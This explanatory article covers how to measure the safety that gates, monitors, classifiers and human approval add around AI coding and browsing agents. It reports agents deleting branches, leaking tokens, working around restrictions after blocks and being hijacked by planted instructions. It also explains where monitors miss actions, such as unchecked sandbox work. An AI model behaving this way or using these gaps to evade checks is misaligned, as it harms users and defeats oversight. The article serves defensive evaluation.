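# Measuring how much safety an oversight architecture adds to a single AI agent

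## Agents, overseers and the two kinds of error

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or moves money, reads the result and picks its next step, sometimes for hours without a pause. Its mistakes therefore take effect directly, whereas a chatbot only returns text and a person decides what to do with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and in another an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

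The article traces dangerous actions to four causes. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve in order to finish the job. It may misjudge what an action affects, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own.

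Companies that deploy agents surround them with checks. An oversight architecture is everything placed around an agent to catch or stop harmful actions, and a layer is one component of it that can catch an action on its own. The safety an architecture adds is the difference between the harm expected without it and the harm expected with it.

### The layers around an agent

Fixed rules are the simplest layer. A rule matches an action by its form (for example, a command that deletes folders recursively) and always returns the same decision. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, cites Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed policy to every tool call. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents. For each proposed call, the software's permission function allows it, prompts a person, or denies it. Hard safety checks run before the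 ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot override them. Prompting and denying both count as a hold, meaning a decision to block an action or send it for review.

A gate is any layer, whether a rule, a model or a person, that decides before an action runs whether it may proceed. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions and flags harmful ones, before or after they run. A monitor that reads actions beforehand and can block them works as a gate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, sorts checks by timing. Some vet a proposed tool call, some track information flow and state changes during the run, and some inspect the traces and side effects afterwards for audit and repair. Timing matters when measuring safety because a flag raised afterwards prevents only the harm that someone can still undo. For example, a user can usually restore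 a deleted file from backup but can't recall a leaked password. OpenAI built an intermediate design for long-running sessions, a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm.

A council is several models that vote on or discuss the same action. Its behaviour depends heavily on the voting rule. If one objection is enough to hold an action, the council will catch at least as much as its best member, but it will also stop any legitimate work that a member objects to.

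Human approval is the oldest of these layers and still one of the most common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found a mechanism for it in 15 production systems, some of which require approval for each tool call and others a single approval for a whole plan. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around agents, adds two variants. A person may review results after the agent has acted but before the work continues, or step in only when there is a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation.

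People approve nearly every prompt these systems show them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign that many users approve the small requests by reflex. That may well be right, but an approval rate cannot establish it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

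Real deployments combine these layers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Gusto, a business software company, does this. A proxy with its own guards screens the agents' traffic to outside tools, a classifier then judges individual actions, and one engineer still checks every call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

### Four outcomes and three rates

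Whatever the layer, a decision to hold an action or let it through can turn out in four ways.

| | The oversight holds the action | The oversight lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The action is harmful | Correct hold | Miss |
| The action is authorised and safe | False hold | Correct pass |

Three rates follow from counting the cells:

- catch rate = correct holds ÷ (correct holds + misses)
- false-hold rate = false holds ÷ (false holds + correct passes)
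- base rate = (correct holds + misses) ÷ all actions, counted in real use

Statisticians call the catch rate recall. One minus the catch rate is the miss rate, or false-negative rate, and the false-hold rate is the false-positive rate. The approval figures above combine misses and correct passes, the two cells of the right-hand column, so they are a poor measure of how well people review.

The catch rate uses only the top row of the table and the false-hold rate only the bottom row, so a tester can estimate the first from a set of harmful actions and the second from a sample of ordinary work. The base rate has to come from real use, where it is hard to observe because a monitor's log leaves out what the monitor missed. IT Brief Australia reported on a monitor that OpenAI uses to review its own staff's coding agents after they have acted. In five months it covered tens of millions of agent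 runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate attack exercises. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. These numbers suggest a very low base rate of serious misbehaviour in that setting, but they establish it only if the monitor missed little. OpenAI's evidence for this is that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported separately.

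Filling in the table also requires somebody to label each action, and the label often depends on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Stopping that command is a correct hold if the user meant only local copies, but a false hold if the user meant the remote branches.

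Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A gate that holds everything has a catch rate of 100% and is useless, and a gate that holds nothing never causes a false hold, so a catch rate means little without the false-hold rate beside it. Opinions differ on how to weigh the two errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), which discusses AI systems that warn laboratory staff of hazards, treats a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a laboratory adviser but too simple for a gate on an agent, because enough false holds can change how people use the gate and so produce misses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent interruptions drive users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to switch off its restrictions altogether or write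 very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

### Two deployed gates

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both put a model where a person used to click "approve", and both have published measurements.

Auto mode checks each proposed action in a fixed order. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user's rules are applied first and determine the outcome for any action they match, with some exceptions. When auto mode starts, the software disables rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Next, it approves read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory, except edits to certain protected locations. Nearly everything else, such as shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a second model whose only task is to block or allow actions.

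In the design that Anthropic published in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check, with an instruction to err towards blocking. Actions that pass it run at once. If the check flags an action, the same model looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so the catch rate of the two stages together cannot exceed that of the first alone. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage removed most of the false holds but added some misses.

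The designers also limited the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the output of its tools, which might include hostile text from a web page. But if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up.

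After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system resumes prompting the human user. A separate probe scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning to what the agent reads. The probe doesn't block actions, so it affects only what the agent does next, and the four-outcome table does not capture that effect.

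Codex works in a sandbox, which OpenAI describes as the technical boundary on where it can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected. The agent works without review inside this boundary but must request approval to cross it. With auto-review, described in OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the request goes to a separate reviewing agent, which decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

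The reviewer in Codex gets some context that auto mode's classifier lacks. It receives a compact transcript that typically includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. This also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The snapshot doesn't record which decisions were right, so the seven denials may include false holds and the 713 approvals may include misses. The denial rate also depends heavily on the denominator, since the reviewer denied about 1% of the requests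 it saw but only 0.07% of all the agent's actions.

Catch rates require the same care. A gate that reviews 720 of 10,000 actions cannot catch anything in the other 9,280, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent might do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. In auto mode, edits to project files also skip the classifier. A catch rate measured on actions sent straight to the reviewer describes only that layer. The whole architecture may do better, because the sandbox stops some harm by itself, or worse, because some harmful actions never reach the reviewer.

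### Why a monitor's accuracy does not say what it adds

Suppose a company runs an agent that takes a million actions a month and uses a monitor as a gate on those actions. The monitor has a catch rate of 95% and a false-hold rate of 0.5%. The agent first runs on an old model that attempts something harmful once in every 100 actions. The company then switches to a new model that does so twice in every million, and leaves the monitor unchanged. All the numbers are invented, and those in the table are monthly averages.

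| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 10,000 | 2 |
| Correct holds | 9,500 | 1.9 |
| Misses | 500 | 0.1 |
| False holds | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 99.46% | 99.50% |

With the new model, the monitor still catches 95% of harmful actions, but it now stops about two a month instead of 9,500, while the company's staff deal with as many false holds as before. About two holds in three were justified with the old model, compared with about one in 2,600 now, and a person who has to review them will soon stop expecting to find anything. The monitor's accuracy has risen slightly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9998% on the new model, because almost every action is safe and it would label all of those correctly.

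Radpour argues that evaluators should ask how much safer the whole system becomes when a layer is added. The example shows why a monitor's own scores are not enough to answer this, since the answer also depends on how often the agent would have done harm without the monitor and how severe that harm would have been. If one of the new model's two attempts would have wiped a customer database with no backup, stopping it might justify all 5,000 false holds. Added benefit is therefore a difference in expected harm, not in the number of actions stopped. The rate of two in a million depends on the work the company currently gives the agent as well as on the model, and it could climb steeply if the agent began to read web pages containing planted instructions.

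## Defining what oversight adds

Added benefit is a counterfactual quantity, since both of its terms concern the same agent on the same tasks:

added benefit = expected harm without the oversight − expected harm with it

Each harmful outcome counts in proportion to its severity. The formula uses expected values because an agent given the same task twice may take different steps. Nobody can observe both terms for a single real task, since the agent ran either with the gate or without it. Testers therefore run a fixed set of tasks both ways, ideally many times, and compare the averages.

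Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, set out such a comparison as a two-by-two table. Their agents worked with a critic, a second model that predicts in mid-task whether the agent is going to fail and intervenes if so. They measured task success and not safety, but the same table works for harm:

| | Harm with oversight | No harm with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without oversight | Unchanged | Rescued |
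| No harm without oversight | Newly harmed | Unchanged |

Let p be the share of tasks that end in harm without oversight, r the share of those that the oversight rescues, and d the share of the harmless tasks that it turns harmful. The share of tasks ending in harm then falls by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). The critic in this study was accurate. It gave a randomly chosen failing run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On a set of research questions, this cut the success rate of an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while an agent built on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. The critic helped on a household simulation where agents nearly always failed, but even there the best setting raised one agent's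 success only from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Harm is usually much rarer than task failure, which makes the condition harder to meet. If 1% of tasks end in harm and the oversight rescues 90% of them, it prevents more harm than it causes only if it turns fewer than about 0.9% of the harmless tasks harmful, assuming all harms are equally severe.

### Per action, per task or per deployment

Harm per task is a better unit than harm per action, even though a gate decides on actions, because oversight changes how many actions the agent takes. If an agent makes several harmless attempts after each hold, its harm per action falls even if the total harm is the same. The tester fixes the number of tasks, so harm per task doesn't have this problem.

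Even on the same tasks, whether oversight appears to help can depend on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with that model, includes a test in which an automated attacker planted instructions in 40 coding scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The testers ran several models with and without probes that scan tool results for such instructions. For Claude Mythos 5, the probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance could easily explain both changes, since successful attempts fell only from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000.

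Over a whole deployment, the same oversight can affect the total harm and the chance of any harm at all differently, and either may be what matters. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one task in 1,000 and a gate halves that rate. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of harmful tasks falls from ten to five, but the chance of at least one stays above 99%, so the gate does very little for a company that a single leak would ruin.

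Oversight can also change how much work people give an agent. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users may have been more productive anyway. But if a gate does lead people to hand over 25% more work of the same kind, total harm falls only if harm per task falls by more than 20%. The definition above leaves out this effect because it holds the tasks constant. Harm per task is the better unit for comparing architectures, but anyone deciding whether to deploy one should then multiply that figure by the amount of work they expect.

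### The factors behind a prevented harm

A hold on a harmful action is only one step towards preventing harm. For a single layer, the harm prevented over some period is the product of six quantities:

harm prevented = number of actions × base rate × share of harmful actions the layer sees × catch rate on those × share of catches after which the harm does not happen by another route × average severity

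The added benefit is this product minus any new harm the oversight causes. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a company's agent performs 100,000 tasks a month at 20 actions each.

| Factor | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 actions |
| Base rate | 1 in 20,000 | 100 harmful actions |
| Share the gate sees | 80% | 80 harmful actions reviewed |
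| Catch rate on those | 90% | 72 held |
| Share of catches with no other route to the harm | 75% | 54 harms prevented |
| Average severity | $2,000 | $108,000 of harm prevented |
| New harm caused by the gate | $8,000 | $100,000 added benefit |

Without the gate, the company would expect to lose $200,000 a month. A gate with a catch rate of 90% therefore removes half of the harm, which comes to $1 per task or five cents per action. Developers usually publish the catch rate, but improving it would help least in this example. A perfect catch rate would save another $12,000 a month. Letting the gate see every harmful action would save another $27,000, and ensuring that no held action led to the same harm by another route would save another $36,000.

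Multiplying averages works only if the gate is equally good at preventing mild and severe harms. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful actions cost $500 each and the other ten cost $15,500 each, which gives the same average of $2,000. If all 54 prevented harms were mild, the gate would save $27,000 instead of $108,000, before subtracting the new harm. It is safer to calculate the result separately for each type of harm and add them up.

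Published figures for most of these factors are incomplete. Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% reached the reviewer, but the calculation needs the share of *harmful* actions that did. That share may be much higher, since harmful actions such as sending data to an outside server require leaving the sandbox, but the snapshot doesn't show whether it is.

Trębacz and colleagues measured catch rates on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager agent actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the extra misses were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's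 decision to allow them. If that is right, weighting cases by severity would reverse much of the drop.

Less is known about what happens after a catch. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), a paper by the developers of a guardrail, reports on agents that revised their plans after safety feedback. The agent did not switch to a different unsafe tool call in any of 31 cases. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could still be several percent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, in real use inside the company, monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). The calculation needs the rate of workarounds per hold, but this denominator includes all the completions in which no layer blocked anything. If holds were as rare as in OpenAI's snapshot, at 0.07% of actions, and each completion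 contained one action, a rate just below 0.01% could mean that nearly one hold in seven led to a workaround.

Severity is the hardest factor to quantify. Anthropic grades the severity of real sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage to a production system, such as deleted rows in a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of its entire source code. These scores rank harms, but their average has no clear meaning, because the leak is surely more than ten-sevenths as bad as losing some rows. Measuring the benefit that oversight adds therefore requires at least a rough estimate of how large each harm is.

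### New harm caused by the oversight

The $8,000 in the example might come from jobs that a hold interrupted halfway, such as a database migration that left some records in the old format. Fable 5.1's system card documents a less obvious way that oversight can cause harm. A classifier redirects requests it flags as related to cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack with planted instructions. In a coding test with an automated attacker, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

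This comparison has a weakness because the classifier chose which requests went to which model, so the 369 may have been easier cases. Claude Opus 5 allows a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic reported its results on what appears to be the same test before and after adding the reroute. The success rate was 0.56% of attempts in the Opus 5 system card, which measured the model without safeguards, and 2.68% in the Fable 5.1 system card, which included the reroute. Claude Sonnet 5, which the classifier did not reroute, has practically the same rate in both documents, which suggests that the test did not change. The classifier thus seems to have made injection almost five times as likely to succeed in this setting.

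The classifier is meant to prevent people from using the model for cyberattacks. An injection test doesn't measure that benefit, so it can't show whether the classifier does more harm than good. The new harm also depends on the attacks used. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 planted instructions, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally rarely whether the request was rerouted (0.06%) or not (0.07%).

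### Absolute and relative reduction

Testers can report a reduction in harm as a difference (absolute) or as a share of the original harm (relative), and the two measures may rank the same gates in opposite order. The firm Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and Auto-review, and its results show how much the two measures can differ. Anthropic, which makes one of the two products, commissioned the test and published the results in August 2026.

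Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. The firm gave both products the same browser tools. It had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the tested models, and no one optimised them against either gate.

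Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) when the model ran in Codex's Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. With Auto-review, 42 of 720 succeeded (5.83%). Attacks on the three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks switched off, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. With auto mode, none succeeded.

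Anthropic's perfect score is very little evidence of how much safety auto mode added, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, and a gate that approved everything would have scored 99.91%. Auto mode may still be a strong gate. It made a large difference in a browser test in the Opus 5 system card, which used 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each and included models that were much easier to attack.

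| Test | Agent's model | Without the gate | With the gate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol (Auto-review) | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points | 69% |
| Trajectory Labs | Claude models, average (auto mode) | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points | 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 (auto mode) | 29.7% | 0% | 29.7 points | 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 (auto mode) | 0.93% | 0% | 0.93 points | 100% |

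Auto mode has a larger relative reduction than Auto-review in every row. Auto-review's absolute reduction was over 140 times the reduction auto mode achieved in the Trajectory Labs test, and auto mode's absolute reduction was about 30 times as large for Mythos 5 as for Sonnet 5. These figures don't show which gate is better, because the two were never used with the same model. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible with a small true success rate, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

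The relative reduction is easier to apply to settings where attacks are more or less common, provided the attacks are of a similar kind. The absolute reduction is closer to the added benefit, but an attack test measures it per attack, and most real tasks contain no attack. If an agent met one planted instruction in every 10,000 tasks, the 13.2-point reduction would prevent about 1.3 harms per 100,000 tasks.

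### When the added benefit is negative

Oversight that gives an agent more information can make it less safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested guardrails built around a predictor, a model that forecasts the outcome of a proposed action. It compared three settings. In the first, the agent had no predictor. In the advisory setting, the agent could consult one and could ignore its answer. In the enforced setting, the predictor checked every eligible action, and a gate made the agent revise any it judged unsafe. The same model served as agent and predictor.

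One of the two environments was digital office work with rules about permissions and information flow. Safety adherence there is a score from 0 to 100 that drops with each violation, with a cap on the total deduction for each type of violation. Task completion uses the same scale and gives partial credit for unfinished work. Each cell below shows adherence, then completion.

| Agent's model | No predictor | Advisory | Enforced |
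|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The advisory predictor lowered adherence for two of the four models, by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM. The drop for GLM could be noise, because Qwen's adherence without a predictor varied between 76.8 and 78.8 when Zhao and colleagues ran the same setup three times as a baseline for different comparisons. The drop for Qwen is more convincing, because adherence also fell when they replaced its predictor with Gemini-3.7-Flash (by 5.9 points) or DeepSeek-V4-Flash (by 4.8).

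A possible reason, based on the records of individual runs, is that a wrong forecast can replace caution the agent would otherwise have shown. This is a new harm in the sense of the formula above. In one run, an agent about to publish a document received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks. When agents consulted the predictor, they nearly always changed their next action, but at most a fifth of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

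In the office environment, enforcement raised adherence by 2.7 to 10.1 points across all four models, but GLM's task completion fell by 8.4 points. Results were less favourable in the second environment, a simulation of household tasks. The share of runs that completed the task and passed every safety check rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. Because this measure combines safety with completion, some of GLM's drop may come from unfinished tasks.

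Zhao and colleagues also reversed the predictor's verdicts, so that the gate blocked what the predictor considered safe and passed what it considered risky. Qwen's safety adherence in the office environment rose to 90.1, higher than with the original verdicts, while its task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a decision to deploy should rest on the benefit minus the value of the legitimate work lost.

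## Choosing the baseline and matching the runs

The first term in the definition of added benefit is expected harm without the oversight, which depends on what the tester leaves in place after removing it. A company without a particular gate might let the agent run unchecked, write the gate's rules into the agent's instructions, block a few actions with a fixed rule, or ask a person to approve each request. The same gate can add a lot of safety compared with one of these alternatives and none compared with another.

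### Types of baseline

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The bare agent | How much harm does the whole architecture prevent? |
| The agent with the policy in its prompt | What does enforcing the rules add to stating them? |
| A simple rule | Is a more elaborate gate worth its extra cost? |
| Human approval | What changes if the gate joins or replaces a reviewer? |
| A gate that always allows or always holds | Does the gate distinguish harmful actions from safe ones? |

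The bare agent is the right baseline only for a company that would otherwise run the agent unchecked. If the company already has a rule or a reviewer, a comparison with the bare agent overstates the new gate's benefit, because it includes harm that the existing rule or reviewer would have prevented anyway.

Nobody needs to run the trivial gates to know their scores. The catch rate and the false-hold rate are both 100% for a gate that always holds, both 0% for one that always allows, and both 10% for one that holds a random tenth of all actions. The catch rate minus the false-hold rate therefore shows how far a gate improves on blind holding. (A council also needs a baseline with the same computing budget, because it uses several times as much computation as one model.)

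### One experiment with several baselines

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, compared a gate for business transactions with several alternatives on the same cases. A seller agent built on the model Qwen-plus negotiated with 50 simulated buyers, ten each of five difficult types. Some made extremely low offers, some tried to get private data and some tried to talk the seller into a different role. The seller's minimum price was 90 and the buyer's maximum was 120. Code checked these two limits and three other rules, which covered private data, the seller's role and the format of prices. A violation counted only if the offending action took effect.

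| Version of the seller | Negotiations with a violation | Deals reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Policy in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Price-floor rule | 42% | 50% |
| Reference monitor | 0% | 62% |
| Organizational Control Layer, blocking only | 0% | 60% |
| Organizational Control Layer, full | 0% | 94% |

The reference monitor and the blocking-only version stop a proposal that breaks a rule and do nothing more. The full version also replaces the proposal with a corrected one, for example by raising the price to the minimum, and then checks the replacement.

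The full layer lowers the violation rate by 94 percentage points compared with no control. The reduction is 42 points compared with the price-floor rule, because that rule alone already prevents more than half of the violations. The full layer prevents no more violations than the reference monitor, but its deal completion rate is 32 points higher.

Stating the policy in the prompt did not help. The rate of 98% is higher than with no control, but only by two negotiations out of 50, which could easily be chance. This result is weak evidence about prompts in general, since the buyers were there to push the seller into breaking the rules.

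The evaluator used the same coded rules that the gate enforced, so a rate of 0% confirms that the code worked but not that every deal was safe in a broader sense. For instance, the privacy rule checked for terms such as "password" and for long card-like numbers, but it did not cover a promise to settle the payment outside the platform.

Shi and colleagues did include such promises in a later experiment, where a language model judged the violations. Compared with a baseline that already had fixed checks, three learned rules cut the share of adversarial negotiations with a violation from 57.0% to 31.1%. However, the prompt told the seller to be deliberately vulnerable and to leave safety to the external control layer. Shi and colleagues warn that this seller's violation rates don't show how a normally instructed seller would behave. A weakened agent is useful for testing whether a gate works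 at all, but it makes the added benefit look larger than it would be in real use.

### Human approval as the baseline

Human approval is the natural baseline for products that replace it, such as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

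The testers caught 143 of the commands and auto mode caught 937, with 137 caught by both. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The catch rate was 13.6% for the testers and 89.0% for auto mode. What either one adds depends on what the company already has:

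- Adding the gate to human review catches another 800 commands, and 800 ÷ 1,053 is a gain of 76.0 percentage points.
- Adding human review to the gate catches another six, a gain of 0.6 points.
- Replacing human review with the gate gains 800 and loses six, a net gain of 75.4 points.

With both layers in place, 110 commands (10.4%) would still get through. Human review therefore lowers the share that gets through by 13.6 points for a company with no other check, but by only 0.6 points for one that already runs the gate. This assumes people review the same way when a gate is present. They might pay less attention if they expected the gate to catch everything, or more if they saw far fewer prompts.

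The study is a limited measure of human approval in real work. The participants were hired testers in an environment built for the study. They may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each saw only one planted command, which was "clearly dangerous", so the results may not carry over to subtler cases. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless work.

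Even within the study, the human baseline fell as sessions went on. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Replacing the human reviewer with auto mode therefore raised the rejection rate by about 72 percentage points early on and about 84 late in a long session.

Many users don't have a human reviewer to replace. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. The right baseline for a session without prompts is the bare agent, and the gate would add the full 89 points on the study's commands.

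### Matching the runs

Once the tester has chosen a baseline, the two sets of runs should differ only in the oversight. The first step is to choose the tasks before seeing any results, since a tester who has seen them may be tempted to keep the cases where the gate did well. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, a 2026 study of whether guards react to superficial features of their input, uses what it calls a frozen cohort of 64 agent steps, half of them safe and half unsafe. The researchers selected these steps before running any guard on the edited versions, but they had already looked at the labels and at earlier guard outputs, so the selection was not entirely blind.

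The next step is to hold the agent constant. In *StepGuard* (2026), most of the experiments with live agents use a single model as the agent and vary only the guard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) treats guardrails as interchangeable modules on one fixed agent and compares how many safe tasks the agent completes with and without them. Changing the model at the same time can outweigh the effect of the oversight. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that, without a guardrail, GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs on a set of airline customer-service tasks, compared with 20% for GPT-5. Anyone who compared a guarded GPT-5 with an unguarded GPT-4o would credit the guardrail with a 32-point reduction in rule-breaking that came from the model.

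Each task also needs several runs. Shi and colleagues ran their full control layer on the same 50 buyers with the same random seeds in two separate experiments. It reached a valid deal in 94% of negotiations in the first and 88% in the second. The seeds controlled the test software but not the output of the model, which ran on a provider's servers. The second experiment also tested a rival system, ToolGuard, which scored 92%. In this matched comparison, the control layer was four points behind, a gap that chance could explain. If they had reused the control layer's score from the first experiment, it would have been two points ahead.

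Finally, the oversight has to act on a running agent so that the test includes what the agent does after an action is blocked. A tester can easily get a catch rate by showing a guard a list of prepared actions and counting its correct decisions, but this leaves out the agent's response. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer and tests it both on prepared actions and during whole tasks. During whole tasks, a blocked agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries.

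### Replaying a run from the moment before the action

Two live runs of the same task can diverge long before the gate affects either one. The agent may attempt a harmful deletion in the first run but not in the second, for reasons unrelated to the gate. These chance differences average out over enough runs, but the number needed becomes large when harm is rare.

Replay removes much of this noise by giving both runs the same history. *StateGuard* (2026) uses replay to produce training data for data-analysis agents. Its software reproduces a recorded run exactly up to a chosen point, substitutes a different action and runs the rest live. To measure a gate, a tester would restore the state just before a harmful action, hold the action in one copy and let it pass in the other, then continue both copies several times. The difference in harm between the two copies is an estimate of how much safety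 the gate adds at that point. Replay works only if the tester can restore the environment, which is easy for a folder of files but not for a website that other people are using.

Hong and colleagues used a related method to find out how often an unguarded agent breaks rules. They studied symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code that reject any tool call that breaks a rule. In the baseline runs, the guardrails only recorded violations and blocked nothing. Some checks need information that the original tool does not request. For example, the tool for cancelling a ticket takes only the ticket's number, but the guardrail also needs the user's ID to confirm that the ticket belongs to that user. Adding this field to the baseline tool might have changed the agent's behaviour, so the software took a detour each time the agent called such a tool:

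1. It paused the run and went back to the moment before the agent chose the call.
2. It offered the model a version of the tool with the extra field.
3. If the model made the same call and filled in the extra field, the guardrail checked the result and recorded any violation.
4. The run then resumed from the earlier moment with the original call, so that the detour left no trace in the agent's history.

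If the model could not supply the extra information, the run counted as unsafe. If it chose a different call, the software tried up to five times and then recorded the outcome as unknown. With GPT-5 on the 50 airline tasks, 20% of runs were unsafe and 10% were unknown. The guardrails reject every call that breaks one of their rules, so the unsafe rate with them in place is zero. They therefore reduce the unsafe rate on these tasks by 20 to 30 percentage points, depending on how many of the unknown runs broke a rule. This estimate covers only the rules that code can check.

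The full policy was in the agent's prompt in every condition, so the figure measures what enforcement adds to instruction. It also shows that an agent with the policy only in its prompt can still commit many violations, even when most users are not trying to cause any. Task success was 68% without the guardrails and 70% with them, a difference well within chance.

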